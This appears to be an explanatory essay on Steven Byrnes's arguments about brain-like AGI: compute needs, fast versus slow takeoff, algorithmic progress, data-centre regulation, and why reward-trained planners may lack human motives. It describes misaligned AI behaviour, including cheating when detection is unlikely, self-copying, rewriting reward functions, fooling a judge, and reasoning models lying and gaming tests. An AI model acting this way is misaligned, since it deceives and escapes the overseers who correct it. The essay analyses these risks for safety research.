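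The second reply is right that a dangerous algorithm is just as dangerous whoever discovers it, but the discoverer affects what happens next. If LLM agents find it, they will probably do so inside a large company with vast computing power, a security team and some experience of monitoring AI systems. If a few academics find it, they may publish it before anyone sees what it can do.

### How much computing a brain does

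Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card would be enough both to train an AGI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²².

The usual way to estimate the brain's computation is to count signals. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, started from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match what the brain does. A high-end gaming card performs around 10¹⁴, so Byrnes's guess is towards the low end of this range.

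Byrnes's training estimate of 2 × 10²² operations implies a still lower rate, about 3 × 10¹³ a second over twenty years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds). That would mean either that the brain computes less than most of Carlsmith's range implies, or that an artificial system could learn from much less experience than a person. One card running at 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years to finish training. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips instead. He says this would take a couple of weeks, though the chips would need about three weeks at full speed.

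Memory is a bigger obstacle. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes's estimate holds only if most of that detail is redundant, or matters to a living brain but not to a program. That is possible, since brains are made of unreliable cells, but nobody can check without knowing the brain's algorithm.

### From irrelevant to superintelligent

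Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest ability to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything clearly impressive. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says that in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, researchers and AI systems do millions of person-years of work to make the same transition.

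Byrnes's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that a brain-like system, unlike an LLM, can't become useful early by repeating what people know. By the time it does something that LLMs can't, it has already overcome most of the obstacles he can imagine. Going further takes more artificial neurons, more speed and more copies. At the low end of his estimate, a single training run could go from obscurity to superintelligence in a week.

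The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 that the speed of takeoff depends on the effort going into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually expect both to rise, with effort rising faster as AI contributes to the work. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low, at least during takeoff. In his scenario, takeoff is fast even if the AI never works on improving itself. He thinks companies may never release an early version, because their engineers' time would be better spent making the system smarter.

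### The case for a slower takeoff

Greenblatt thinks a weaker version of brain-like AGI would come first. Researchers would build a system a thousand times less efficient than the brain, run it on an enormous cluster, and combine it with LLMs or with imitation of human text. Brains can't imitate as directly as LLMs do, but engineers could add that ability to a brain-like design. He expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

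Greenblatt also questions how fast a system would pass through the human range. He reads AlphaGo Zero's results as showing that ten times as much compute raised its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. If a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above, going from one to the other would take roughly 25 to 560 times as much compute at that rate (Greenblatt says 30 to 300). He expects a slower rate in practice, around 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, which would require about 38,000 times as much.

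But a data centre with 100,000 H100s has about a million times the computing power of one gaming card. If human-level AI ran on one card, a large company could immediately supply 38,000 times as much compute. Greenblatt's numbers are therefore compatible with a fast takeoff from an algorithm that needs little compute, though a rich company would probably finish before a small group in a basement. His case for gradual progress relies mostly on the claim that the algorithm will need a great deal of compute when it first works.

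Byrnes can't think of anything that would hold such a system at the halfway stage for years, letting it do impressive work but keeping it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He adds that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can look up missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Greenblatt answers that efficiency itself would be the obstacle, because closing a thousandfold gap with the brain takes a lot of research. He doubts that an outline and the existing literature would be enough to work out the rest.

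Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks. Byrnes allows up to two years, so this estimate doesn't quite contradict his view. Greenblatt also sees the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, since people who expected a sudden takeoff hadn't predicted that investment.

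### Have learning algorithms improved gradually?

The history of LLMs seems to support Greenblatt, because the computing needed to train them to a given standard has fallen steadily. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months, which compounds to about a 1,400-fold reduction over seven years. A new paradigm might need a similarly long series of improvements.

Byrnes disputed this history in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He estimates a factor of about 3 from designs that use only part of the network on each token, 1.5 from five smaller changes and 2 from everything else, which multiply to about 9.

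Much of Byrnes's evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period in which algorithms had supposedly become 22,000 times as efficient. At small scale, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes explains that some changes help more as models grow. If the transformer's advantage over older networks is ten times larger in a big model than in a small one, then building bigger transformers looks like a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has improved them.

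He also considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. He concludes that researchers soon get close to the best a method can do with the data and hardware they have. He thinks a brain-like learner would not depend on large datasets or large machines, so it could improve even faster.

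A reader of the post's first version objected that RLHF and RLVR should count too, because a small model with them can match a much larger one without them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such methods and finds that the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter replied that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used far more computing than necessary.

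Byrnes doesn't consider the history of LLMs very strong evidence either way. Better data might also matter for a brain-like system, because it would need environments to learn from, and choosing good ones could take as much patient work as preparing text does now.

### Regulation through data centres

Training a leading LLM takes thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so governments can monitor it. Byrnes thinks such monitoring will be of little use against the next paradigm, because he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to have enough hardware once the method is known. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 500 times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²².

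Restricting the research would be harder still, because the people working towards a new paradigm mostly experiment with small models and publish the results. Byrnes considers a ban on such work too unlikely to discuss. He also complains that campaigns against LLMs can help these researchers, who present their work as a safer alternative. Many call it more "controllable" or "interpretable", and he thinks most of them believe it.

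If Greenblatt is right, data-centre rules would still cover the first dangerous systems, and governments might have a year or more before cheap versions spread. That would be a reason to have the rules in place early. For LLMs, the evidence favours limiting computing over limiting algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on computing, because many past improvements helped more at larger scale.

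Byrnes concludes that researchers have to solve the safety problem before the new paradigm looks important. He doesn't expect much help from early brain-like systems, because he thinks that by the time one could do useful safety research, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it.

### Where decent behaviour comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from June 2025, Byrnes argues that an LLM's decent behaviour is a by-product of imitation. Pretraining makes a model write like the people in its training text. If they usually answer a worried question kindly, the model becomes more likely to do the same. In his view, the model picks up human motives along with human behaviour.

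A brain-like system would learn from people without adopting their motives. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but it wouldn't learn to want to queue or to care whether the man gets his turn. Most people do pick up some of these motives from others, but Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives, which a programmer would have to build in for the system to treat people as more than part of its environment.

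Trying to make such a system good by rewarding good behaviour can teach it to cheat when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose it gains 1 point by cheating on a task and loses 10 if its supervisor notices. Cheating then raises its expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. These rewards give the system a reason to estimate that chance but no reason to dislike cheating itself. Byrnes expects a capable system to behave well only as long as it has to.

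The reward may also fail to match what the programmer meant. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. A planning system has another problem, because it judges a plan by V, its learned estimate of future reward, before any reward arrives. Normally, a reward lower than expected corrects V. But if the plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late to stop it.

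Imitation seems much safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. Part of the imitator might still develop goals of its own, which is a harder problem. The paper answers that such a part would only ever have affected a prediction inside a computer, so the simplest model of its situation gives it no reason to think about taking over the world. This argument is persuasive for a pure imitator, but an LLM that has also had a lot of RL training is not a pure imitator.

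### Tests that go out of date

Fixed weights make LLMs easier to test. A developer can test a model in a thousand situations and then give customers a copy with the same weights. A brain-like system changes whenever it learns something, so it may work out dangerous knowledge that it lacked when it was tested. Its plans and motives may also change once it understands options it hadn't thought of before.

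Developers could save a copy of the system each day and test it, but the results would describe the system only as it was when they saved it. A supervisor also can't rely on checking a sample of the system's decisions. If the system has spent six months planning a company, each decision depends on what it has learned so far, and a weaker AI can't tell whether a decision is sensible without learning most of the same things.

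Byrnes doubts that LLMs could build new sciences by continually changing their weights. If they could, he told Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a podcast episode from early 2026, they too would gradually become more ruthless. He thinks the weight changes would have to be selected by whether they lead to results, because a new science has no human text to copy.

One reader suggested repeating a model's character training as it learns, much as people interpret new experiences through values they already hold. Byrnes answered that this training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behaviour. The further the weights move from that text, the less reliable this connection becomes. A separate judge with fixed weights would avoid this problem, but a system under strong pressure to please the judge would learn to fool it.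 Byrnes admits that nobody has designed the kind of system being debated, so one can conclude only that good character in today's LLMs doesn't guarantee good character in ones that keep learning.

Marblestone shares the underlying concern. He told Patel that it is probably possible to build very powerful reward-driven planners without most of the human brain's reward functions, and that such planners might therefore pursue a goal like maximising paperclips. LLMs already learn language without the social drives that children rely on. If he is right, the world was lucky that LLMs came first. Ten years ago, systems like AlphaZero seemed the more likely route to powerful AI, and they did not learn from human behaviour as LLMs do.

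### Is reinforcement learning changing LLMs already?

That luck may not last, because developers now train LLMs with more and more RL. Byrnes describes the possible effect with three kinds of behaviour. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's tendencies are reliably nice, 5% are nice only until betrayal pays, and 35% are rude or incoherent. RLHF removes the last group. The other two look the same to a human rater, so they grow together, to about 92% and 8%. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which favours the 8%. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

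When Byrnes wrote this, his evidence was a general argument and complaints from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he warned against reading too much into such reports about OpenAI's o3, because the model was lying to customers when it was receiving no rewards, and nobody outside the company knew whether cheating had earned rewards in training.

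Later models haven't settled the matter. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that METR endorsed no estimate of its time horizon. But by early 2026, Liron had found that coding agents could do long jobs and then stop and wait for instructions, which made him slightly less pessimistic. Byrnes told him that the labs had partly learned to limit the damage from RLVR, but when pressed for a number, Byrnes still put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 90%, mostly because of the paradigm he expects to follow LLMs.

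A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, another of his posts, suggested that LLMs might become powerful planners and still have human-like goals, because RL would build on a base of imitation. This is the most hopeful possibility for LLMs, but it depends on RL staying a fairly small influence. If Byrnes is right that RLVR adds little, LLMs should stay fairly human-like but may never reach superintelligence. If RL can make them superintelligent, they become more like the systems he fears. How much of a system's behaviour comes from rewards may therefore matter more for safety than whether it is an LLM.

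### Copying human kindness

Human brains also learn from rewards, and most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes takes this as proof that some reward function produces real concern for others, and he is trying to work out what it is. He guesses that the part of that function responsible for compassion and following norms is equivalent to a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. The January 2026 version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* treats designing such a function as the central unsolved problem.

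In Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone explains it, social feelings develop much as a child learns to dislike a bitter berry. Primitive circuits detect faces and perhaps signs of friendliness, and the brain learns which of its concepts predict those circuits' responses. Someone could therefore feel ashamed of offending a famous scientist even though evolution built no knowledge of science into the brain.

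A reward of this kind could depend on what a system is thinking, not only on what it visibly does. Byrnes thinks this is how to solve the cheating problem, since a person with a conscience feels bad about a theft even if nobody will ever discover it. He is also more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often compares training an AI to evolution. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting innate drives, whereas programmers could write those drives directly.

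Some anatomical evidence supports this picture. Surveys of mouse brains find many more cell types in the regions that supply innate responses than in the cortex, as one would expect if most of the genome's detailed instructions for the brain concern those regions. But nobody has identified the circuits for compassion. Marblestone wants to map all the connections in a whole mouse brain and in the human steering subsystem, then compare mammals with different social instincts. He thinks serious progress would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. With a very large effort, the work might be ready in ten years, which is about when he expects the AI it is meant to make safe to arrive.

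Even an AGI with a perfect copy of human social instincts could be dangerous, because people with normal instincts have started wars and run death camps, and an AGI could think a hundred times faster than they could. Marblestone, describing Byrnes's view, says that a system needs far fewer drives to become intelligent than to have human-like ethics. Curiosity and a few others might be enough for intelligence. If so, a more immediate worry is that anyone who reverse-engineers the brain is likely to build an intelligent system well before they can give it human-like ethics.
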